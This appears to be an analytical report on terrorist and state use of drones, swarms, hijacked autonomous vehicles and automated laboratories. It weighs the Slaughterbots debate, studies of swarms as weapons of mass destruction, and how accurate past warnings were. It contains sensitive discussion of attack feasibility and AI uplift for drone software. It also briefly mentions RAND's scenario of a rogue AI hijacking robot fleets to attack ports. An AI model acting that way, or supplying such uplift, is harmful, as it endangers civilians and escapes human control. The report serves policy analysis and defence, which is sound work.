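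The central idea is scalability. According to World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016), autonomous weapons matter less for being better than soldiers than for having an effect that grows with their number. The argument has four steps:

1. If software chooses the targets, nobody has to supervise each weapon.
2. A weapon with no person inside or behind it can be very small and cheap.
3. Factories can then make it in enormous numbers. Russell imagines a million in one shipping container.
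4. A few people can therefore launch as many weapons as they can buy.

Russell concludes that such drones would be selective weapons of mass destruction. A swarm could kill the members of one ethnic group and leave the city's buildings intact. Attacks could also escalate gradually from ten deaths to a hundred thousand, without crossing an obvious line like the first use of a nuclear bomb. The first step in his argument is almost true by definition, but the others are predictions about engineering, industry and the arms trade.

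Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, replied within weeks. He called the film "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2017). He accepted that the technology existed, but he judged four other assumptions questionable at best, according to quotations in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018). Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark jointly answered him in January 2018, and *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces much of their reply.

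| Assumption in the film | Scharre | Russell and his co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones | Doubts that they would do so to have a weapon of mass destruction | Factories already make small anti-personnel drones, and an arms race will make them smaller and cheaper |
| No defence works | Every military technology has a countermeasure; chicken wire could stop the film's drones | In the Blitz, after 40,000 bomber sorties, British countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective |
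| Governments cannot keep such weapons from terrorists | Doubts it for military weapons, but thinks crude versions made from hobby drones are impossible to stop | They would probably cost less than a rifle, and a rich group could buy millions on a black market |
| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | Doubts it | Autonomy is what would let a non-state group attack on that scale |

In his final reply, Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed about what engineers could build but disagreed about how politics and institutions would respond (excerpted in CNAS, 2018). He expected non-state groups to attack with more drones and greater autonomy, and eventually with swarms. But he thought it unlikely that these attacks would ever reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction (Scharre, 2018, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*).

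### Which assumptions have held up?

The prediction about mass production has held up best. Tens of thousands of drones now operate on the front lines in Ukraine, and Bateman and Feldstein (2026) describe states and non-state groups racing to mass-produce them. Governments make these drones to fight armies, as Scharre would have expected, but that does little to weaken Russell's case, because drones built to kill soldiers can also kill civilians.

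The more serious gap is in autonomy. Most drones in Ukraine still have human pilots, so an attacker who stole a warehouse of today's typical drones would need people to fly them. The argument from scalability fails if every weapon needs a pilot. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre said he expected swarm warfare to arrive over the next several decades.

Some autonomous weapons exist. Russell's main example is the Kargu, a Turkish quadcopter-style drone about the size of a dinner plate, whose maker has advertised autonomous attack and face recognition. He cites a 2021 UN report that found Kargus in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. He reads this as an autonomous attack, though the word "remotely" leaves some doubt about whether a person chose the targets. Even if he is right, the attack involved a few drones on a battlefield.

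A single drone that can find a person is also much easier to build than a working swarm. In Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), Russell estimated that three good graduate students could build such a drone in six to eight weeks. Project Pilot, in which an AI model wrote software for following a person, gives his estimate some support. Russell thought a crash programme with the best scientists would produce mass swarms in less than two years. A sceptic in the discussion of *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* pointed out that there was no public programme three years after the film, and took this as a sign that such weapons were neither so easy to make nor so useful. The possibility of secret programmes weakens that inference, but a cheap and decisive weapon would be hard to keep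 out of a war as long as Ukraine's.

Scharre was right that countermeasures exist, as the interceptions in Haugstvedt's data and the jamming in Myanmar show. The Blitz is a poor comparison, because defenders could not jam a bomber's crew or catch the aircraft in a net. But attackers adapt too, as they did by turning to fibre-optic drones, and this weakens Scharre's point. Trench Art, a newsletter on military technology, describes a Ukrainian prototype that uses spinning razor wire to cut the fibres, though nobody knows whether it works. Jamming radio links or cutting fibres would not stop an autonomous drone, because it would have neither.

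Whether a defence works also depends on how many drones arrive. A system that has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each drone, independently of the others, has a 79 per cent chance of stopping all of 24 drones (0.99²⁴). Against Russell's million, it would let through about 10,000. So the dispute over defences cannot be settled without knowing how many drones an attacker could launch. Price also matters. War on the Rocks points out that shooting down a thousand-dollar drone with a million-dollar missile is a losing strategy.

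Most civilians have no such system protecting them in any case. Kallenborn and Sullivan note in *From Autonomy to Swarms* (HSToday) that homeland defences have often relied on jamming, which works badly against autonomous drones. Police who shoot at a drone above a crowd may injure people below.

The evidence on supply is mixed. Russell compares small autonomous weapons to the Kalashnikov rifle, of which he says 75 million are in private hands. He adds that companies openly sell autonomous weapons, whereas no company sells biological ones. The Kargus reached Libya despite a UN arms embargo, which supports his argument. But when China restricted exports, the price of a suitable drone doubled for Myanmar's resistance.

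Russell and his co-authors also wrote that the Islamic State's estimated 2015 budget of $2 billion would probably have been enough for millions of weapons. At $1,000 each, it would have bought two million if the group had spent nothing on anything else. But the Islamic State was an organisation that governed cities, and a group that size is easier to find and attack than a small cell.

Readers of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, an online essay, argued over whether a terrorist group could make such weapons itself. One thought the software would need repeated trials, which are hard to hide from intelligence services. Another replied that once several armies mass-produced autonomous drones, smugglers could supply finished ones. The second argument seems stronger in the long run, but it depends on armies first buying such drones, which they have mostly not done so far.

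### When is a swarm a weapon of mass destruction?

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and terrorism, tested Russell's label against the reasons for treating some weapons as a special class. Kallenborn defines a swarm as a group of drones that exchange information and change what they do in response. By this definition, a thousand drones on pre-programmed paths, like those in the display for the 2018 Winter Olympics, are not a swarm.

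He applies three tests:

- **Degree of harm.** Swarms pass, because a large enough swarm can exceed any casualty threshold.
- **Morality.** Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons cannot reliably spare civilians. A swarm whose human operators approve each target can, so it does not belong with them. A fully autonomous swarm could not, in Kallenborn's view, tell a soldier from a farmer who happened to be holding a rifle.
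- **Method of action.** Swarms fail, because they injure people with ordinary bullets and explosives instead of disease, poison or radiation.

Kallenborn concludes that only armed, fully autonomous swarms count as weapons of mass destruction. He expects them to be highly effective against crowds and other unprotected people, but a poor deterrent because many defences might work against them. They would also be poorly suited to secret assassinations, because a swarm is loud and conspicuous and leaves wreckage.

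The test of harm is too easy to pass. Ten thousand rifles could also exceed any threshold, but ten thousand people would have to fire them at once. A swarm needs only a small number of people behind it, which was Russell's point from the start. The moral test is flawed because it measures how well the software tells soldiers from civilians, which may improve. A swarm with excellent recognition could then drop out of the category while remaining just as able to kill a crowd, and a terrorist who wants to kill civilians has no use for the distinction anyway. Russell, too, now regards the campaign's early focus on accidental targeting as a mistake.

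Drones in a swarm could pass errors to one another, which separate drones cannot do. Kallenborn told the Future of Life Institute that one drone might mistake a civilian for a soldier and pass the mistake to 10,000 others. This could cause mass casualties that nobody intended, so it is more a reason for armies to be careful than a form of misuse.

Calling a drone swarm a weapon of mass destruction has practical effects. Treaties ban such weapons from the seabed and from orbit, and a UN resolution requires states to keep them from non-state groups. The label may also affect public opinion. In a 2012 poll that Kallenborn cites, 17 per cent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria, but 63 per cent would have supported it if Syria's government used chemical weapons on its people. He suggests a "swarm score", based on the number of armed drones and the power of their weapons, to decide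 which swarms qualify for the label.

Russell has considered a simpler rule, a ban on autonomous weapons below a certain size. Its precedent is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding projectiles. The rule would let the major powers keep autonomous submarines and tanks while prohibiting weapons that somebody could launch by the thousand. Russell prefers a total ban, partly because he expects a black market to develop and manufacturers to push constantly against any size limit.

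In 2020, Kallenborn could not find any attack by a true swarm. The closest case was an attack on two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018 with 13 homemade drones. Russia said it stopped all of them and that nobody was hurt. The group that claimed the attack said it had destroyed an air-defence launcher, but Kallenborn could not confirm this.

### Many drones, few pilots

*A Plague of Locusts?* (Kallenborn, Ackerman and Bleek, 2022) is the most direct study of whether terrorists might use many drones at once. It treats the threat as a function of motivations and capabilities, close to Singer's formula but without the numbers, and draws on research into suicide bombing, air power and terrorist innovation.

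Attackers might use several drones together to kill many people, strike precisely, overwhelm defences and attract publicity, at less risk to themselves. Drones can also fly over the concrete barriers that cities installed against car bombs. But the attackers need considerable skill, which is hard to acquire, and they may fail in public. A group could develop the capability itself, get it from a sponsoring state, steal drones or take them over by hacking.

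*Swarming Terror* (2022), a summary by the same three researchers, explains why controlling many drones is harder than buying them. Anyone can order 50 online, but the researchers cite an estimate that one pilot can manage only about four at once before the mission starts to fail. At that ratio, 50 drones would need 13 pilots and a thousand would need 250, while most terrorist cells have only a handful of attackers. A large organisation could train more pilots, which a lone attacker cannot do, but it would then have to coordinate them.

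Drones that coordinated themselves would not need pilots, but building them is harder than flying a single drone because they have to combine data from many sensors, avoid one another and divide up the work. Affordable drones also carry only small payloads. Kallenborn and colleagues ask why a terrorist would not simply use a truck bomb, like the one that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995.

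The size of actual attacks fits this account. The 2018 attack in Syria used 13 drones, and the largest case Haugstvedt recorded up to the end of 2023 was a Houthi attack with 17. In January 2024, the Houthis launched at least 18 drones and three missiles, according to HSToday, and later that year Myanmar's resistance sent 24 drones against Meiktila. The largest of these attacks used less than twice as many drones as the first, although drones became far cheaper and more common over the period. If buying drones had been the main obstacle, the attacks should have grown much faster.

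That slow growth would be a bad guide to the future if software replaced the pilots, because the limit would then disappear quite suddenly. The estimate of four drones per pilot dates from 2008, and open-source software already helps one person manage several. AI could provide real uplift here, since what is missing is software and AI models are good at writing it. However, Project Pilot tested a single drone in an office. Success there is weak evidence that a model could get hundreds of machines to work together outdoors, and even weaker evidence that a novice could test the result without anyone noticing.

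Kallenborn and colleagues judged jihadist and other Middle Eastern militants the most likely to try, because the Islamic State, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis had already used drones. Past behaviour is sensible evidence of intent, and the Houthi attacks support their judgement. But a rebel movement in South-East Asia carried out the raid on Meiktila, and it had neither a jihadist ideology nor the history with drones that those four groups had in 2022. Like the Houthis, it was fighting a long war, had territory to practise in and faced an enemy with an air force. Those conditions may predict large drone attacks better than ideology does.

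Kallenborn and Sullivan think a non-state group would find it quite difficult to copy Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine used 117 drones. However, they expect such groups to use more drones and more AI. They advise analysts to compare drones with the alternatives, because "novel does not mean better".

### Fleets that somebody else owns

In RAND's worst case, a hostile state or a rogue AI exploits a flaw common to many kinds of robot and attacks the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to fuel storage in the area, while other vehicles block roads and railways and keep emergency services out. Vermeer and colleagues estimate that a million people live or work close enough to be at risk and the attack would disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity.

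The scenario requires all of the following:

- **A shared flaw**, or several flaws that the attacker can use at the same time.
- **Lasting control**, so that the machines keep obeying after the first strange movements.
- **Useful positions**, with enough machines near the target and able to reach it.
- **A slow shutdown** by the operators.
- **Explosives**, which an ordinary delivery robot or taxi does not carry.

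The need for explosives is the most awkward requirement for the attacker. Even if many machines shared a flaw, someone would have to obtain the explosives and load each machine by hand. That would involve the purchases, accomplices and risk of arrest that the hijacking was supposed to avoid. An attack that used only the machines' weight and speed would avoid this problem, but it would suit crowds and traffic better than fuel tanks.

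Many vehicles can share a single flaw. In July 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles in the United States after two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, remotely took control of a Jeep while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. The mobile network operator soon blocked the route they had used, which protected the cars before most owners had installed the repair. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over the safeguards on its driver-assistance system and sent out the repair as a software update. A manufacturer or network operator can therefore sometimes reach a whole fleet quickly, although a hijacker would try to use the same route or cut it off.

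Hijackings by outsiders have been much less dramatic. In September 2022, somebody placed fake orders that sent dozens of Yandex taxis to the same part of Moscow and caused a traffic jam. The taxis had human drivers, so the attacker controlled only the bookings. In 2024, hackers took over household robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted abuse at their owners through the speakers. These hackers did control the robots, but robot vacuums can do little physical harm.

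When a fleet fails by accident, the vehicles may just stop. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street until the company suspended its service. A standstill injures few people directly, though it can delay ambulances, as in the RAND scenario. The incident is only partly reassuring about hijacking, because engineers design a car to stop when it cannot interpret a situation, and a hijacker would want it to keep moving.

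| Requirement | Recalls and failures | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw | Common, sometimes in more than a million vehicles | Whether an attacker finds it first, and whether it gives control of movement |
| Lasting control | Researchers controlled one Jeep; the taxi attacker controlled only bookings | Whether anyone could hold thousands of vehicles against an operator trying to regain them |
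| Useful positions | Dozens of taxis gathered in one place | Whether driverless vehicles would follow such orders |
| Slow shutdown | Speed varies; some owners had to install the Jeep repair by hand | Whether remote shutdown works while an attacker is interfering with it |

If a hijacked fleet were large enough, even a fast shutdown could come too late to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose 100,000 machines share a flaw and 5 per cent of them are moving near people when the attack begins. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, each machine has a 1 per cent chance per minute of seriously injuring one person. Those 5,000 machines would pass California's threshold in just over a minute, and would injure about 245 people in five minutes and 1,300 in half an hour. A fast shutdown would still prevent most of the injuries, but for fleets of this size its speed matters less than whether each machine has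 its own brakes and limits that a remote command cannot override.

A terrorist could also hire or buy a single self-driving car. Kallenborn and Sullivan point out that posts and fences protect a building equally well whether a person or a computer is driving. Customer identity checks and company monitoring of the vehicles would help too, though probably not in every case.

### Chemical and biological weapons

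Analysts say drones might help an attacker deliver these weapons, and automated laboratories might help somebody make them. These laboratories use robots to carry out experiments with little human handling, and some take instructions over the internet. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University showed that a language model could plan simple chemical reactions and run them on robotic equipment. Vermeer and colleagues suggest a possible ban on fully autonomous operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits cannot justify the risk. They do not estimate how close anybody is to such an operation.

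Drones could also make these weapons more attractive to states. Kallenborn argues that armies gave them up partly because the wind might carry the harm to their own troops or to civilians. More precise delivery would weaken that reason for restraint, so a government that already has the capability to make the weapons might want them again.

The earliest terrorist group Kallenborn could find with an interest in drones was Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult that explored using a remote-controlled helicopter to spread a chemical weapon in the 1990s. The cult did not use the helicopter when it attacked the Tokyo underground in March 1995. Members carried the weapon onto the trains themselves, killing 13 people and sending thousands to hospital.

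The cult's biological programme went far worse. Kallenborn, who calls it laughable, told the Future of Life Institute that Aum had resources of perhaps a billion dollars and worked with former members of the Russian military. Even so, one member fell into a vat of what the group believed was a deadly toxin and came out unharmed. Money and equipment were evidently not enough, and a drone could not have helped because the group's product was harmless.

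Published assessments identify obstacles both to acquiring chemical and biological weapons and to delivering them by drone. Kallenborn writes that these weapons can in theory cause enormous numbers of casualties but rarely do, partly because the weather makes them unreliable. Well-funded groups have repeatedly failed to make the more advanced kinds, and neither Boko Haram faction has managed to acquire any. Affordable drones carry little, which limits how much they could help even a group that had such weapons.

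A machine would help a plot most by improving the step most likely to fail. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a group has a 1 per cent chance of making a working weapon and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance of delivering it. Its chance of completing both steps is 0.3 per cent. A drone that guaranteed delivery would raise that to 1 per cent. An automated laboratory that raised the chance of making the weapon to 10 per cent would raise the total to 3 per cent, with delivery unchanged. Aum's record suggests that production was the greater obstacle for its biological weapons, so automated laboratories deserve more attention than drones.

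It is uncertain whether today's automated laboratories would provide that much help. A robot can repeat a procedure precisely, but somebody still has to choose the right procedure, obtain the materials and recognise when a result is wrong. AI models may increasingly supply that judgement, which is why developers' risk frameworks concentrate on the advice a model can give. A company that runs an automated laboratory for outside customers can check who they are and refuse suspicious orders, but it can't control how attackers use equipment they own.

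## How accurate were earlier warnings?

Warnings about drones and robots as weapons go back more than thirty years, but many were too vague to be proved wrong. Rassler (2016) recalls in *Remotely Piloted Innovation* that in 1994 the US senator Sam Nunn imagined terrorists attacking the Capitol with a small drone carrying anthrax. Nunn offered this as an "out of the box" scenario, with no date or probability, so later events cannot refute it.

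To judge a warning's accuracy, a reader needs to know who was expected to attack, with what machine, how autonomous it would be, and by when. Five later warnings include at least some of these details. They are among the better-known warnings, so their record can't be used to estimate how often such warnings come true.

### Cars without drivers

In July 2014, when Google's driverless car was still a prototype, The Guardian published details of a restricted FBI report on driverless cars, obtained through a public records request. International Business Times' *FBI Fears Self-Driving Cars Could Become 'Lethal Weapons'* attributes the report to the Strategic Issues Group in the FBI's Directorate of Intelligence. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2014), the FBI warned that suspects could shoot at the police while the car drove, and that terrorists could load a car with explosives and program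 it to drive to a target. The FBI also expected benefits, such as police cars that could follow a suspect's vehicle without losing it. eWeek quotes The Guardian as writing that the technology could revolutionise car chases "within a matter of years".

More than twelve years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in American cities, but the crimes that worried the FBI do not seem to have followed. The terrorism reviews discussed earlier report no such attack, but they were not designed to find one, and they would not include other crimes, such as a bank robber's getaway.

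Driverless cars arrived, but in a form that gave criminals little opportunity to misuse them. Jalopnik's *Why The FBI Fears Self-Driving Cars Could Be 'Lethal Weapons'* pointed out that the FBI's warning assumed criminals could override the car's software and safety systems. Most cars that now drive with nobody at the wheel belong to companies, which can take them out of service, so a criminal can't simply buy one and change its instructions. An ordinary vehicle was also a simpler weapon, as the 2016 lorry attack in Nice showed. The press accounts of the FBI report describe how criminals might use a driverless car but don't name anyone who wanted to do so.

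Evidence of intent appeared in January 2016, eighteen months after the FBI story, when the British channel Sky News showed footage from an Islamic State workshop in Raqqa, Syria. The Hindu's *Inside a hi-tech terror lab* described a research centre devoted to attacks in the West with "driverless cars" and repaired anti-aircraft missiles. The Express Tribune's *Islamic State working on driverless car bombs* (2016) also called the cars driverless in its headline, but the article says they were remote-controlled. Readers who relied on the headlines would have expected far more autonomy than the group had.

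The National Interest's *Is ISIS Operating a Secret High-Tech Weapons Lab?* (2016) warned that, if the footage was confirmed, ISIS was "much more lethal" than people had thought. But Rassler found that insurgents in Iraq had already been working on remote-controlled vehicles since at least 2011, and that at least four Syrian factions had used them as car bombs. He expected self-driving cars to be the next step, because planners could attack repeatedly until someone caught them.

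The reports were right that the Islamic State wanted to attack Europe. Six months after the broadcast, it claimed the lorry attack in Nice, but that lorry had a human driver. No remotely driven car bomb seems to have reached a European city. In the Middle East, the group already had car bombs with suicide drivers, which *Car Bombs as Weapons of War* (Kaaman, 2019) describes as among its most powerful and versatile weapons. Rassler argued that groups with volunteers for suicide attacks had less need to invest in armed drones, and the same reasoning applies to remote-controlled cars.

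### Rassler's forecast for drones

Rassler's study appeared in October 2016 and looked five to ten years ahead, so the period it covered has just ended. It rated an attack with a single remotely piloted drone as moderately probable, with low-to-moderate lethality. At the time, Rassler knew of only three groups that had successfully used an armed drone in an operation. Only the Islamic State had killed anyone with one. An explosive hidden in its drone killed two Kurdish fighters who were examining it.

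The technique spread quickly. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that by January 2017 the Islamic State had released a video with nearly a dozen examples of modified quadcopters dropping munitions fairly accurately. By 2023, dozens of non-state groups were attacking with drones. Rassler had forecast this well, calling such attacks a "niche" threat but thinking a tipping point was not far off. His estimate of lethality also held up, since the average attack in Haugstvedt's data killed less than one person.

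Rassler expected commercial drones to fly further, carry more and have control links that were harder to disrupt. Some armed groups have acquired fibre-optic drones, which fit the prediction about control links. He also expected autonomy to let one person operate several drones at once, but attacks by armed groups still depend mostly on human pilots.

The study's largest omission was the Houthis, who later carried out more drone attacks than any other group in Haugstvedt's data. Rassler listed 13 countries and territories where terrorists had used drones or shown an interest in them, and Yemen was not among them. He did call Iran a key enabler of drone use by non-state groups, and Iran's help partly explains the Houthis' attacks.

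Rassler was more accurate about Hamas, one of the four groups he credited with a drone programme. He thought drones could have more effect as part of a larger operation, and cited the 2008 Mumbai attack as one they might have strengthened. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used armed, remotely piloted drones in what Clarke and Broekaert (2026), in *25 Years After 9/11*, call a "combined arms attack".

Rassler's study is hard to score exactly because it says "moderate probability" and readers can't tell what number he meant. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. A successful attack gives a score of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if "moderate" meant 60 per cent, and 0.49, about three times as bad, if it meant 30 per cent.

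A warning can also change when others repeat it. The Combating Terrorism Center noted that CNN had covered the study under the headline "Report warns of ISIS developing drones for chemical attacks". Rassler discussed that danger but also explained why most groups give up on chemical weapons. Anyone who judged the study's accuracy by the headline would be judging it by its most extreme case.

Rassler quotes an older forecast that was especially accurate about autonomy. In 2011, the American academic John Villasenor wrote that terrorists and insurgents would acquire drones that they could guide by video straight into a target. He called it "a question of when and not if". West African insurgents now use drones in this way. But Villasenor gave no deadline, so his forecast could never have been proved wrong.

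### The cleaning robot

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) covers technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, so its warnings have a deadline of February 2023. It illustrates physical attacks with a fictional incident report in which someone hides a bomb in a cleaning robot of the same brand that a German ministry uses. The robot cleans alongside the ministry's own machines until it recognises the finance minister, then approaches and explodes.

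No such attack is known, but Brundage and colleagues did not intend their scenarios as definitive forecasts, so this one doesn't count as a failed prediction. It was also closer to real events than it may look. Six months after publication, attackers tried to assassinate Venezuela's president with remotely piloted drones, which did not have to get past doors and guards or recognise anyone. Brundage and colleagues had noted that open-source software for detecting faces and navigating was already easy to find, so the main reason the scenario has not happened is probably that a simpler weapon was available.

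The earlier forecast was that attackers' capabilities would grow faster than defences, except at heavily guarded places such as airports and military bases. The reasoning was that drones and software were spreading cheaply while defences were expensive. This forecast fits later events reasonably well. Armies have learned to stop many drones, while most public places have no protection against them.

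Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to make attacks more frequent and harder to attribute. Drone attacks did become much more frequent, and most of those recorded in Mexico remain unattributed. However, most of the increase involved human pilots and cheap hardware. The 2018 report acknowledged that falling hardware costs increased the threat even without AI, so the growth in drone attacks does not prove that its predictions about AI were right. No armed group is known to have launched a swarm of thousands of tiny drones like the one the report mentions, which *Slaughterbots* had dramatised three months earlier.

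The report warned that some of the most worrying attacks might come from small groups and individuals. So far, large organisations have done most of the damage. The Houthis and the Islamic State together account for 61 per cent of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data.

| Warning | Deadline | Right actor? | Right degree of autonomy? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villasenor, 2011 | None | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Came true |
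| FBI, 2014 | "A matter of years" | Named nobody | Too high | No confirmed case |
| Press reports on the Islamic State, January 2016 | None | Yes | Too high in the headlines | Attacks in Europe, with human drivers |
| Rassler, October 2016 | October 2026 | Partly; missed the Houthis | Right for single drones, too high for groups of drones | Mostly came true |
| Brundage and colleagues, February 2018 | February 2023 | Partly; large groups led | Too high | More attacks, mostly with pilots; no cleaning robot |

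Three of the five warnings overestimated how much the machine would do by itself, and Rassler's did so in part. None underestimated it. This pattern could change if software replaces pilots, but it is a reason to be cautious about a new warning that depends on full autonomy when the attacker already has a simpler method.

### Did the warnings prevent the attacks?

The absence of a predicted attack does not always mean that the forecast was wrong. Brundage and colleagues described what was likely "if adequate defenses are not developed", and they wanted readers to develop those defences. If defences follow and no attack comes, the outcome is consistent both with the forecasters' claim that the warning worked and with the sceptics' claim that there was never a threat.

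Interrupted attempts provide the best evidence for prevention. Besides the groups that had flown armed drones, Rassler counted seven cases in which somebody had a drone and apparently wanted to arm it. The authorities stopped six of these plans, although some might have failed anyway. In the seventh case, the attackers chose a different way to deliver their weapon.

Crediting a published warning with foiling a plot requires evidence that officials acted on the warning, that their measure was in place before the plot, and that the measure stopped it. The FBI caught Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned to attack the Pentagon with drones, through an undercover operation. Agents had to find a man who wanted to kill people, which they could have done without a forecast about drones.

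There is no known series of foiled attacks involving driverless cars. If prevention explained the absence of attacks, it should have left some evidence, such as arrests, refused customers or failed break-ins. Car companies may have unpublished records of such events, which could help settle whether prevention is the explanation.

If a defence works, attacks should decline where it exists and continue elsewhere, or attackers should change their methods, as one resistance group in Myanmar did in response to jamming. The 2012 London Olympics are much harder to interpret. British planners worried about several threats from the air, including drones carrying biological weapons, and the armed forces put missiles on the roofs of tall buildings. No attack came, which could mean that the missiles deterred someone or that nobody had planned one.

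Rassler observed that the media tended to exaggerate drone incidents even when there was no demonstrated threat, and thought this publicity could encourage terrorists to choose drones over other weapons.

Some accurate warnings have no effect. Clarke and Broekaert cite an August 2001 intelligence memo warning the US president that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States. Al-Qaeda attacked the following month. They also point out that the 1997 US national security strategy did not mention al-Qaeda, a year before it bombed two American embassies and killed more than 220 people. False alarms waste money, but a government can make a worse mistake if it responds to them by ignoring unfamiliar threats. CSIS adds that the September 11 attackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide terrorism, in a new way. Terrorists can therefore surprise governments even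 though they prefer familiar weapons.

### Current warnings that a reader could check

Anniversaries of September 11 often bring new warnings about technology. *Terrorists Are Using Drones Now. And That's Not the Worst of It* (Gartenstein-Ross and Cianciolo, 2017) was published for the sixteenth anniversary. Three warnings made around the twenty-fifth, in 2026, have no deadline, so this report adds dates and thresholds so that they can be scored.

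*25 Years After 9/11, Lawmakers Warn US Security Framework Is 'Fraying'* (New India Abroad, 2026) quotes the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman asking a House Intelligence Committee hearing in May 2026 what would stop a terrorist group from importing commercial drones and attacking a major urban centre. In *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11, the United States Is Unprepared*, Hoffman calls drones the most pressing terrorist threat. He cites more than 400 illegal drone flights over US airports in the first quarter of 2025 and about 150 drones a day crossing the Mexican border. Like the unexplained flights over military bases, these are weak evidence of intent. A testable version of his warning is that, by the end of 2029, a non-state attacker will use one or more commercial drones to kill or injure at least ten people in a US city of over 500,000. If such an attack happens, investigators should record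 whether a person or software chose the target.

**Small cells that combine technologies.** Clarke and Broekaert report that Rassler now warns of lone actors and small cells who blend commercial technologies in unexpected ways. The word "unexpected" makes this difficult to test, because almost any new attack would seem to confirm it. A stricter version would be: *by the end of 2029, a court or official inquiry in Europe or North America will find that five or fewer people injured somebody in an attack that relied on at least two of the following: an armed drone, a 3D-printed weapon and an AI model.*

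In *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones*, Ruberry (2026) reports analysts' view that the jihadi movement can no longer mount operations as sophisticated as the September 11 attacks, but that advanced technologies now pose "equally dangerous" terrorist threats. Taken literally, that is a very strong claim, because the 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. A testable version could be that terrorist attacks that depend on drones or AI will kill at least 3,000 people in Western countries in the ten years to September 2036. At the average of 0.79 deaths per attack in Haugstvedt's data, that would take about 3,800 drone attacks.
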